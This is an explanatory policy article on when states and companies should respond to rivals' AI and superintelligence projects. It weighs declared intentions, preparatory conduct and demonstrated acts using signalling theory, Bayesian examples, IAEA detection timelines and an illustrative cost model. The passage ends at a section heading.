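# Responding to declared intentions or demonstrated conduct in AI governance triggers

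## What are declared intentions, demonstrated conduct and triggers?

Governments and companies that fear a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project have to decide what to react to. They can react to a declared intention, meaning what the rival says it will do, in a speech, plan, law or filing. They can react to preparatory conduct, meaning observable steps that make an act possible, such as building a data centre. Or they can wait for demonstrated conduct, meaning the forbidden or feared act itself, once it has been observed or proven. A trigger is a condition that, once someone judges it met, permits or requires a stated response. Arms control treaties, military threats, AI laws and the safety policies of AI companies all contain triggers, and much of the dispute over them is about how early in a rival's project they should apply.

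Suppose a government announces a national programme to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some months later, the legislature funds the programme, the programme orders 100,000 specialised chips, and contractors construct a building with its own power supply to house them. Two years after the announcement, engineers start a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. A rival state that has watched all of this has to decide at which step to respond. On the day of the announcement, it has the most time to act but knows the least. Once the run is under way, it knows much more but may have only weeks left. After the run, it may be too late to do anything about the finished system.

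### The AI terms in the example

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work and how long they run. If a programme has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 per cent of that capacity, it performs about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. With 20,000 of the same chips, it would need 500 days to reach that total. A rival who counts the chips therefore learns how fast the programme could train a model, but not how much training it has done. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the limit of what anyone has achieved, which some laws define as a number of operations.

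Nobody has yet built superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would far exceed that level. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that many people now expect general intelligence within a decade. A rival who hears the announcement therefore doubts both whether the speaker will really try and whether anyone who tries can succeed.

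Fully automated AI research means AI systems developing their successors without human researchers. Many people fear a feedback loop in which AI improves the engineering of AI, the improved system does the same job better, and progress accelerates into an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and colleagues think the loop's early stages are arguably visible already in the work that coding agents do for AI engineers, though they also cite sceptics who doubt that change could come so fast. The loop may need no new construction, so a programme could move from ordinary research to the kind its rivals fear without outside observers seeing any change to its buildings.

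### The evidence ladder

The steps in the example form a ladder of evidence. Each higher rung tells the rival more and usually leaves it less time.

| Rung | In the example | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The speech | An aim that the speaker wants some audience to hear | Whether the speaker means it and is able to do it |
| Funded plan | The budget vote | That the aim has won real money against other claims | Whether the money will buy what the plan describes |
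| Preparatory conduct | The chip order and the building | Capacity, and roughly the earliest date at which the act is possible | The purpose of that capacity |
| Forbidden act | The start of a banned training run | That the developer has crossed the line | How capable the resulting model will be |
| Effect | The finished model in use | Some of what the rival can now do | Abilities the rival has not yet used |

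An event's place on the ladder depends on the rule in force. If a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, starting such a run is the forbidden act. If no treaty exists and a rival fears only the finished superintelligence, the same run is preparation. No treaty now sets such a limit, so a state that responded to an AI project today would be responding to an act it feared, and it would have set the threshold itself. Two rivals could disagree in good faith about whether the same training run was the act itself or only preparation.

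Real projects also do not always climb the ladder in order. A secret programme skips the statement and may hide its budget, so the first thing a rival sees is a building. A company seeking investors may announce plans to build superintelligence and never raise the money for the chips. A higher rung is also not always better evidence of purpose than the one below it. A budget law that names a superintelligence programme is better evidence of what a government wants than a large order of chips, because the chips could be for almost anything.

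### What a trigger consists of

A workable trigger has five parts, as this invented treaty clause shows: *If an undeclared data centre draws more than 100 megawatts, a joint commission may, by majority vote, send inspectors, who leave when they have accounted for the chips.* The parties observe electrical power, the threshold is 100 megawatts, the commission decides whether to respond, the response is an inspection, and the inspection ends when the inspectors have accounted for the chips.

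Each part can fail even if the others work. Power use is fairly easy to observe from outside, but it is only a proxy for what the parties care about, since a data centre that hosts shopping websites also draws power. A developer who knows the threshold can stay under it by building two 90-megawatt sites and linking them. The choice of judge matters as much as the threshold. If each state judges for itself, the state most eager to act decides whether it may, but if a commission must be unanimous, the accused party can block the finding. Many threats in international politics don't name a judge, and some don't specify the response ("there will be consequences"). This vagueness gives the threatening state room to back down but leaves the target with very little idea of what it must avoid.

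Drafters most easily forget to specify when a response should end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, does include such a limit. Its notes allow military action as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, with any force to stop once the threat has clearly gone. This limit is sensible, but applying it takes further evidence that the threat has gone. Destroying a data centre stops training there, but copies of a half-trained model and the people who know how to finish it may be elsewhere. If the parties have not agreed beforehand on what would show that the danger is over, a single strike can turn into a longer military campaign.

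### From a question to an airstrike

The mildest response to a rival's project is to ask about it. Requests for inspection are stronger, followed by export controls and sanctions, which might cut off chips, cloud services or finance. Sabotage, by cyberattack or by agents on the ground, is more severe still, and open military force is the most severe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers deterrence as an alternative to an AI race, describes covert sabotage as one option and physical attack as a last resort. The paper favours deterrence in some respects, but says such threats risk military escalation and are likely to slow AI development without halting it for good.

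"Responding early" can therefore mean different things. A diplomat who asks for an explanation on the day of the speech responds early, and so does an air force that bombs the half-finished building. People who argue about whether to act on intentions often have different responses in mind, and would agree more than they expect if they said which ones. Unlike harsher measures, questions and inspections also produce evidence. A rival that asks may get a convincing answer or an informative refusal. Sabotage tends to destroy evidence, and it gives the target a reason to hide whatever it builds next.

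Strategists distinguish between preventive and pre-emptive uses of force. The Royal Australian Air Force defines a preventive strike as military action to stop an adversary from acquiring a capability for attacking, and a pre-emptive strike as an attack in response to an obvious threat of attack. Pre-emption therefore responds to an attack believed to be imminent, while the danger that prevention addresses is expected later. On these definitions, force against the data centre in the example would be preventive at almost every rung, because a training run is not an attack and a state may finish one with no plan to attack anybody. The hard case would be a rival that appeared to be days away from a decisive and irreversible lead, because the danger would be close but would still be a capability. Rendall and colleagues see a general reason for concern about preventive war, since states that feared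 a rival's decisive advantage have started such wars before. They also give reasons to doubt that it would happen over AI, and think it most likely if the other side's leading systems were evidently in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

### False alarms and missed threats

A state can make two kinds of mistake when it sets a trigger. A false alarm is a response to a threat that would not have materialised, as when the rival sabotages the data centre but the programme was only a slogan attached to an ordinary cloud-computing project. A missed threat is a failure to respond in time to a real threat, as when the rival waits for proof and gets it only once the system is finished. Both happened during the Cold War. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union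 ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, and Western governments did not grasp its scale until defectors described it.

With evidence of a given quality, moving the trigger down the ladder produces more false alarms and fewer missed threats, and moving it up does the reverse. Only better evidence reduces both. How much harm each error does depends on the response. A false alarm that leads to an awkward question can be put right with an apology, but one that leads to an airstrike on a nuclear-armed state could do far more harm than the threat the strike was meant to stop. This is a reason to tie mild responses to low rungs and severe ones to high rungs, though this fails if the danger moves from the low rungs to the top faster than anyone can react.

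False alarms can be impossible to recognise afterwards. If a state sabotages a programme and no superintelligence appears, its leaders can say that the sabotage worked and critics can say that there was never anything to stop, and both accounts fit what happened. Missed threats leave clearer evidence, so a government that learns only from its visible mistakes may come to respond too soon.

### Why AI is a hard case

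The chips that train a frontier model can also run models for paying customers or be used for weather and drug research. A large data centre is therefore evidence of capacity but weak evidence of purpose. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, judge that rivals can probably see a good deal of each other's frontier work for now, because it requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. They also point out that if states are to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, security at the leading projects must be strong enough to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for foreign states to monitor progress and interfere with it.

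Software progress is harder to observe than the construction of buildings. A better training method can make a model more capable without changing the number of chips, and overhead photographs will not show the improvement. Even people in the field measure capabilities poorly. Rendall and colleagues contrast AI with planes and missiles, which analysts can count, and describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same published test results and disagree about who is ahead.

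Because so much is hidden, a rival might rely on developers' many public statements. Barnett and Scher note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly aim to build systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. If publicly stating that aim were enough to justify a severe response, several companies would have met the condition years ago.

Governments now talk in the same way, and the United States' statements are unusually hard to interpret. A federal website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and adds, "We intend to win it." Taken alone, that is the speech from the example at the start. But on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence"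 instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and gives the new term the old legal definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. The website's initiatives include faster permits for data centres and "SI literacy" for schoolchildren.

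The motive seems to have been domestic. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the image of a technology that many Americans blame for high electricity prices and lost jobs. A foreign analyst who took the word literally would raise a false alarm, but one who learned to ignore it might miss a later statement that really did mean superhuman AI. The meaning could still change, because the order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days. The term may also spread to company statements. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, will make the term mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, and a binding rule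 could face a challenge in court.

Reassuring statements are no easier to interpret. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a strategy in which the United States would decide not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries, even if it gained very powerful AI, to make preventive war less likely. An adversary would have to judge whether the decision was real. A promise alone gives it little evidence if the promise is cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make falsely without penalty.

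## When should a rival's statement be believed?

Cheap talk can still carry some information, and the listener can learn more from it when the two sides' interests are closer. Economists have worked out this relation exactly for simple cases. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender whose message reaches a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

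Suppose a rival's AI project is some fraction complete, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The observing state wants to prepare exactly as much as the true figure warrants, but the rival wants it to prepare as if the project were 0.1 further along, perhaps to win concessions. The observer can't rely on a precise figure, because it knows the rival would inflate it, but it can believe a vaguer claim. If the rival says "early" below 0.3 and "advanced" above it, the observer prepares for the midpoint of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A rival at exactly 0.3 wants the observer to prepare for 0.4, which is halfway between those midpoints, so it does equally well with either word. Below 0.3 it does better by saying "early", and above 0.3 by saying "advanced". If the rival wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no such dividing line exists, and the observer should ignore whatever it says.

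Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) calls that last outcome a babbling equilibrium, in which the message does not depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's action does not depend on the message. Two states that each fear the other's dominance may be close to it. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* gives a reason why they might not be. A threat over one issue can damage relations on many others, and that risk deters some states that care little about the issue from bluffing, even though the threat itself is only words. Similarly, a government that announces a race for superintelligence invites export controls and a competing programme, so it may hesitate to announce a race it does not intend to pursue.

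### Signals that cost something

Observers learn more from a signal when it would be hard to fake. Sobel illustrates this with the economist Michael Spence's account of education. An employer can see a worker's qualifications but not the worker's ability. Able workers find study easier, so they get more education than less able workers would find worthwhile. Sobel calls an equilibrium "separating" when different types of sender choose different signals, and "pooling" when they all choose the same one.

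An observer can use a costly action to tell a committed rival from a bluffer only if the action costs them different amounts. Suppose that being believed is worth 50 to any rival. A special facility costs a committed rival 30, since it will use the building, and costs a bluffer 60, since it won't, so only the committed rival builds. If the facility costs both of them 30, both build it and the observer learns nothing, even if the sum is large.

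The political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to foreign policy in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which distinguishes two ways leaders can make a claim credible. They can sink costs by taking an expensive step immediately, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they don't follow through, usually by making a public commitment that voters or rivals at home will hold against them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war at the outset.

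Fearon himself noted that this logic fails in some real cases, which he called a puzzle. This may be partly because leaders dislike giving up room for manoeuvre. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s to make US defence commitments believable, but argues that states avoid it in practice. Domestic audiences also play a much smaller part in histories of crises since 1945 than in the model. A president's public vow to win an AI race is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in Fearon's equilibrium.

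Before Fearon, Robert Jervis drew a different distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals that an actor can send easily from indices, which reveal how the actor will behave because they are too hard to fake or too closely tied to its nature. A speech about AI is a signal, while a country's stock of experienced chip engineers is closer to an index because it would exist whether or not anyone was watching. An index can lose its value once a rival knows that others rely on it and finds a way to fake it.

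### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule turns these distinctions into numbers. Let an observer start with a 20 per cent belief that a rival is committed to building superintelligence, and an 80 per cent belief that it is bluffing. The rival then boasts that it will win the race. Suppose that 90 per cent of committed rivals would boast, and so would 60 per cent of bluffers, as Nikita Khrushchev did about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. The new belief is the share of all boasts that come from committed rivals:

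(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66, or about 27 per cent.

If an observer with the same prior belief instead sees a costly facility that 80 per cent of committed rivals but only 10 per cent of bluffers would build, the probability that the rival is committed is 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or about 67 per cent. Committed rivals are less likely to build the facility than to boast, but the facility is more informative because so few bluffers would build it. Treating every boast as proof would raise a false alarm nearly three times in four, compared with one time in three for the facility.

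The result depends heavily on what the observer assumes about bluffers. All figures in this table are invented, and each row starts from the 20 per cent prior.

| Evidence | Committed rivals who would produce it | Bluffers who would produce it | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Facility with no other use | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Ordinary large data centre | 80% | 50% | 29% |
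| Boast, when boasting brings sanctions | 30% | 60% | 11% |

An ordinary data centre may cost tens of billions of dollars and still be hardly better evidence of a rival's purpose than a boast, because it has many civilian uses. To judge purpose, an analyst would need to look for spending that makes little commercial sense, such as hardened buildings or the recruitment of researchers into secret work.

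The last row matters for triggers because once states punish declared intentions, rivals who mean what they say have a reason to keep quiet, while bluffers who want attention at home may keep talking. In the table, a boast then becomes evidence *against* commitment. This feedback is part of Sobel's definition of equilibrium, in which the receiver's beliefs must match how senders behave, and senders choose their behaviour in view of the receiver's response. A government that ties sanctions to future speeches therefore cannot expect them to be as informative as past ones.

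The boast and the special facility are seldom independent evidence. The minister responsible for the facility may also have ordered the boast to publicise it, in which case the boast adds almost nothing. If the two were independent, seeing both would raise the belief from 20 to 75 per cent, but the increase should be smaller when they are linked in this way.

### Can a great power's intentions be known?

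Some scholars doubt that any such evidence is good enough. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2015) argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends, and concludes that competition will remain normal among states. In a later book, he examines cases that supposedly involved mutual trust, including the rapprochement between Britain and the United States and the superpowers' relations at the end of the Cold War, and finds mistrust and a struggle for advantage. His policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, applies the argument to the present. Great powers cannot be confident that others are peaceful, so they strengthen their forces and alliances, setting off spirals that can end in arms races or war.

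*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2016) contains a reply from four critics. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd had both developed theories in which a state that wants only security can reassure others by accepting limits that an expansionist would refuse. Mark Haas and John Owen had traced states' judgements of threat to ideology and forms of government.

Much of this disagreement is about how much confidence "reliable" requires. Evidence that raises a probability from 20 to 67 per cent leaves a one-in-three chance of error, which Rosato could fairly call unreliable. But a government choosing between asking a question and imposing an embargo would still much rather have that evidence. Rosato's pessimism has more force when the response is irreversible, or when a state needs to know what a rival will want ten years from now, after its leaders have changed.

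In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo found that neither leaders nor intelligence agencies gave costly signals the central place that signalling theory predicts. She compared British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American judgements of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts, and on evidence that fitted what they already believed. Intelligence agencies relied on counts of the adversary's weapons, which they had the staff and methods to produce.

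Intelligence agencies also considered intentions. Ramsey and Boerner's *Study in Indications Methodology* describes the National Indications Center, a US office that watched for an attack by the Soviet bloc and China. Mechanical detectors gave tactical warning once an attack was in motion, a few hours ahead at most. To warn earlier, analysts had to estimate the enemy's intentions as well as its actions. Analysts tracking a rival's AI program would face the same pressure to estimate intentions. If Yarhi-Milo's pattern holds, intelligence agencies will still rely mostly on counts of the rival's chips, and presidents will rely on their impressions from summits.

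### National plans and company targets

National AI plans are better evidence of spending than of any desire for superintelligence. In July 2017, China's State Council issued a development plan that aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ministries and provincial governments treat such plans as guidance on what to fund, so a plan affects spending even if no foreigner notices it. But "AI innovation" covers face recognition, factory robots and much else, so a government with no interest in superintelligence could have published the same target.

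American statements vary in authority. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The introduction to an English translation of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article from a Chinese military newspaper, quotes the recommendation in full and treats it as a sign that Washington sees advanced AI as a strategic imperative. The recommendation is very explicit, but the commission has no power to carry it out. It is evidence of what some influential Americans wanted and how they hoped to persuade Congress, and weaker evidence of what the government would do.

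The administration's July 2025 plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and a foreign analyst who read only the title would expect a strategy against a rival. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who would have welcomed one, complain in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the plan lacks geopolitical perspective and mentions China only twice. Turbov (2026) writes in *Beyond the AI arms race* that Washington defines leadership by computing scale, market value and the test scores of frontier models, while Beijing looks to wide deployment and integration into public services. Both governments can therefore promise to lead in AI and mean different things.

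OpenAI has said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which comes close to announcing fully automated AI research, the development many rivals fear most. A public date commits the company slightly, because journalists and investors will notice if it slips. But the penalty is small, and technology companies routinely miss such dates. An ambitious target also helps a company raise money and attract researchers who want to work on the hardest problem in the field. A company that privately expected to need until 2032 might well announce 2028 too.

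Every statement a rival makes about AI has several audiences. Voters may want reassurance about jobs, investors want growth, and recruits want a mission. A foreign intelligence service has to work out which audience the speaker had in mind. Sometimes the mix of audiences makes a claim more credible, because a company that exaggerates its progress to investors may draw scrutiny from regulators. More often, it gives the speaker a reason to boast that is unrelated to the rivalry.

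Foreign governments may also mistake a company's ambitions for its country's. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on Chinese military writers who saw the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. An analyst who thought this way would read OpenAI's 2028 target as a statement of US intentions.

### Is China racing to build AGI?

China's official documents give little sign of such a race. The translator's introduction to Rong and Hu's article sets out the evidence on both sides. China's AI+ Action Plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI adoption (70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030) but none for frontier capability. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in June 2025 that there was little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort and that the story of a race served Western corporate interests. Kyle Chan, at the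 research organisation RAND, reached similar conclusions in February 2026, finding that Chinese policy documents rarely refer to AGI and that President Xi did not use the term in an April 2025 study session on AI with the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body.

Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, took the opposite view, that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. The dispute is partly about how to translate 通用人工智能, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, a much more ordinary aim. The translator thinks Johnson relied on the term without addressing its ambiguity, and that much of his evidence fits general-purpose AI better. The criticism seems fair, but it weakens Johnson's argument without showing that he is wrong.

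Chinese companies are more direct. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI," and the chief executive of Zhipu, another developer, has said that the company exists to explore what AGI ultimately is. They have the same commercial reasons as their American competitors to say this. They also have far less computing power. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much. Sincere intentions matter less to a rival if the speaker lacks the means to act on them, though the gap could narrow.

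The most striking Chinese source in this dispute is Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's January 2025 article in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. Both men work at the National Defense University, which trains the country's most senior commanders, and Hu has held the rank of major general. After introducing the Chinese term, they use the English letters "AGI", which largely removes the ambiguity. They warn that AGI would favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence. They expect armies with little experience of the technology to overestimate what their enemies can do with it. Their closing advice is to learn how to cooperate with AGI and guard against an adversary's surprise attack with it.

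The article shows that senior military scholars were taking AGI seriously. It does not announce a Chinese programme, and the translator found no follow-up. Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 moved on to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. However, Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that he had no insight into China's defence sector, and a state that feared sabotage would not reveal a secret project in its policy documents. The public record is therefore good evidence against an open national race of the kind the American commission proposed for the United States, but much weaker evidence against a hidden one.

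Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing's calls for international rules on AI are insincere. They argue that China intends to cheat and that, because it is behind in models and hardware, it gains if everyone else slows down. But a lagging state would want a slower race whether it planned to comply or to cheat, so observers can infer very little about its sincerity from such calls alone. An offer to admit intrusive inspectors would be better evidence, since a state that plans to cheat has more to lose from inspection than one that plans to comply. Dodge and Hochberg would probably still not be satisfied, because they regard meaningful verification of AI as almost impossible.

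### Promises of restraint

Unlike a threat, a promise of restraint has to convince the rival that the speaker will not act. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise credible enough to avert a preventive war if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every sphere indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage is possible.

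Sunk costs can demonstrate resolve but not restraint. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive United States would gain from using its advantage and a restrained one would not. Suppose either type would lose 10 in a preventive war, and the aggressive type would gain 100 from dominance. To avoid the war, a restrained government would pay up to 10 for a convincing signal. An aggressive government would pay up to 110, because it would also keep the gain from dominance. The adversary cannot identify the restrained government by its spending, since the aggressive one would always be willing to pay more.

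Tying hands could work only if the penalty for breaking the promise were at least as large as the gain, which is 100 in this example. Ordinary audience costs look too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States came out ahead, and a dominant country would have little to fear from foreign anger. A penalty that seems heavy today may be trivial to a state that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, where the people who make a promise may lose office or change their minds once dominance is within reach. The same doubts apply to developers' pledges to one another.

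Their near-term proposals are therefore modest measures that a government would combine, including regular diplomacy, appointing officials with records of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. Each has gaps. One past war powers bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A fast attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end sooner. A reassurance can also alarm the people it is meant for. New oversight rules for secret AI-derived weapons would suggest to an adversary that such weapons were coming.

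Stronger options would put American assets at risk. The United States could house a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. Patell and Guest question how many chips would be enough, when the arrangement should end, and whether an aggressive United States could take the chips back by force. They also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Adversaries would have to be confident that nobody could trick or alter these weapons, and that the rest of the American arsenal was not enough for a first strike. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such constraints today.

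If developers could build AI systems that cannot or will not help with an attack, an adversary would not need to trust American leaders. But developers cannot yet make models reliably refuse certain requests, and the adversary would also need to know that no secret data centre was training a model without the restriction. Even a model that always refused to design weapons might speed up research that others could turn into weapons.

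Patell and Guest are more hopeful when they stop assuming that the adversary is certain of the worst. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other states' independence. If the adversary gives each step a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it puts the overall danger at 12.5 per cent. Measures that persuade it to halve its estimate for the last step lower the total to about 6 per cent, even if they prove nothing about American intentions. That may be enough to make a preventive war look like the greater risk. The promise might not have to be permanent either, if the adversary expects to catch up within a few years.

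## How do delay and error costs decide between early and late responses?

A state that doubts a rival's words can wait to see what the rival does, provided that it would still have time to act afterwards. Waiting for the forbidden act is safe only if

detection time + decision time + response time < remaining breakout time.

Breakout time runs from the rival's decision, or from its first visible violation, to an irreversible result. For example, the programme with 100,000 chips needs 100 days for its training run. A treaty might ban that run because nobody could take back the finished model. If observers notice the run after 40 days, and their government then needs 20 days to decide and another 15 for its response to work, the run stops on day 75, with 25 days to spare. If the developer doubles its chips, the run takes only 50 days and the same response arrives 25 days too late.

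A government that buys better satellites may detect the run a month sooner, then lose that month while its allies argue about the evidence. The rival also needs less time to finish as its preparations advance. Building a data centre usually gives plenty of warning, but a rival that already owns the chips has completed the slowest part before it breaks any rule. If AI systems took over the research, as some forecasters expect, the rival could need even less time.

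### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, has quantified this problem. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to convert each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. The last column gives the agency's long-standing goals for detecting a sudden diversion, which apply where it has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

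| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

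NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the rule behind these goals, which is that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The rule assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb.

Even on that cautious assumption, detection alone can use up all the available time. A state that took 8 kg of plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have bomb parts within ten days, and inspectors might not notice for another three weeks. For irradiated fuel, the three-month goal equals the longest conversion time, so governments would have almost no time to decide or respond. They would have slightly more time than the table suggests, because conversion time excludes transporting the material and assembling the device. The agency also aims to deter states, and one that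 expects to be caught soon afterwards may never try, even if inspectors would be too late to stop its first bomb.

To plan inspections, IAEA analysts list the technically plausible routes a state could take to one significant quantity of nuclear material, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, removing material "for purposes unknown" counts as diversion, so inspectors don't have to prove what the state wanted it for. AI has no accepted equivalent of a significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as in 1980, but inspectors would have to keep revising a limit on training compute as training methods improved.

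### An illustrative cost model

Governments are rarely certain that they will have enough time. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how the chance of being too late combines with the costs of false alarms and missed threats. It uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that the rival will proceed if nobody stops it, and L is the loss if it succeeds.
- C_E and C_L are the costs of an early and a late response.
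- s_E and s_L are the chances that each response stops a real threat.
- d is the chance of detecting the forbidden act in time for a late response.

A state that responds early pays C_E whether or not the threat is real. If it is real, the response fails with probability 1 − s_E and the state suffers the loss. The expected cost is

C_E + p(1 − s_E)L.

A state that waits pays nothing if the rival never proceeds. If the rival does proceed, the state pays for a late response only when it detects the act in time, and it avoids the loss only when that response also works. The expected cost is

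p[(1 − d·s_L)L + d·C_L].

Setting the first expression below the second and solving for p shows when the early response is better:

p > C_E ÷ [(s_E − d·s_L)L + d·C_L].

Let L be 100, C_L 15, s_E 0.9 and s_L 0.8. The thresholds are then:

| Chance of timely detection (d) | Early response costs 10 | Early response costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Never worthwhile |
| 0.8 | 26% | Never worthwhile |
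| 0.3 | 14% | 85% |
| 0 | 11% | 67% |

If the early response costs 10 and d is 0.8, the state should act early when it thinks the rival is more than 26 per cent likely to proceed. Near that threshold, almost three in four early responses would be false alarms, but their cost is low enough to justify acting early. If d is 0.3, the threshold falls to 14 per cent, because a state that waits will probably miss a real threat.

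If the early response costs 60, the formula gives a threshold above 100 per cent at d = 0.8, so even a state that was certain the rival would proceed should wait and stop it in the act. At d = 0.3, early action is worthwhile only if the state's belief that the rival will proceed is above 85 per cent. The boast in the earlier example raised an observer's belief from 20 to 27 per cent, just enough to justify the lower-cost response when detection is good. The boast and the special facility together raised it to 75 per cent at most, which would not justify the response that costs 60 even when detection is poor.

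A modest change in breakout time can move d from one of these values to the other. Suppose that inspectors arrive without warning and are equally likely to discover a violation on any of the 50 days after it starts, and that decision and response take 35 days. If breakout takes 75 days, inspectors must discover the violation in the first 40, so d is 0.8. If breakout takes 50 days, they must discover it in the first 15, so d is 0.3. If inspectors came every 50 days on a known timetable, the rival could start the day after a visit and complete breakout before the response in both cases.

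Many disagreements about AI are about L, the size of the loss. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the response that costs 60 would be worthwhile at probabilities above 22 per cent, even at d = 0.8. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody will therefore accept drastic action on fairly weak evidence. But if the cost of the response also rose tenfold, to 600, as it might for a strike on a nuclear-armed state, the response would again never be worthwhile.

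The case for waiting also assumes that a late response would do little harm. A rival with a nearly finished system might fight hard to keep it, so late action could be as violent as an early strike. If the harm from each were 60, the early strike would be worthwhile at d = 0.8 once p passed 81 per cent.

The formula treats early and late action as alternatives, which fits an airstrike better than a request for an inspection, because a state that makes the request can still use stronger measures later. With d at 0.8, each real threat left to the late response causes an average loss of 48. If a request carries a loss of 1 and halts three in ten real projects, it is worth making once p exceeds 1 ÷ (0.3 × 48), or about 7 per cent.

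### What a state can learn by waiting

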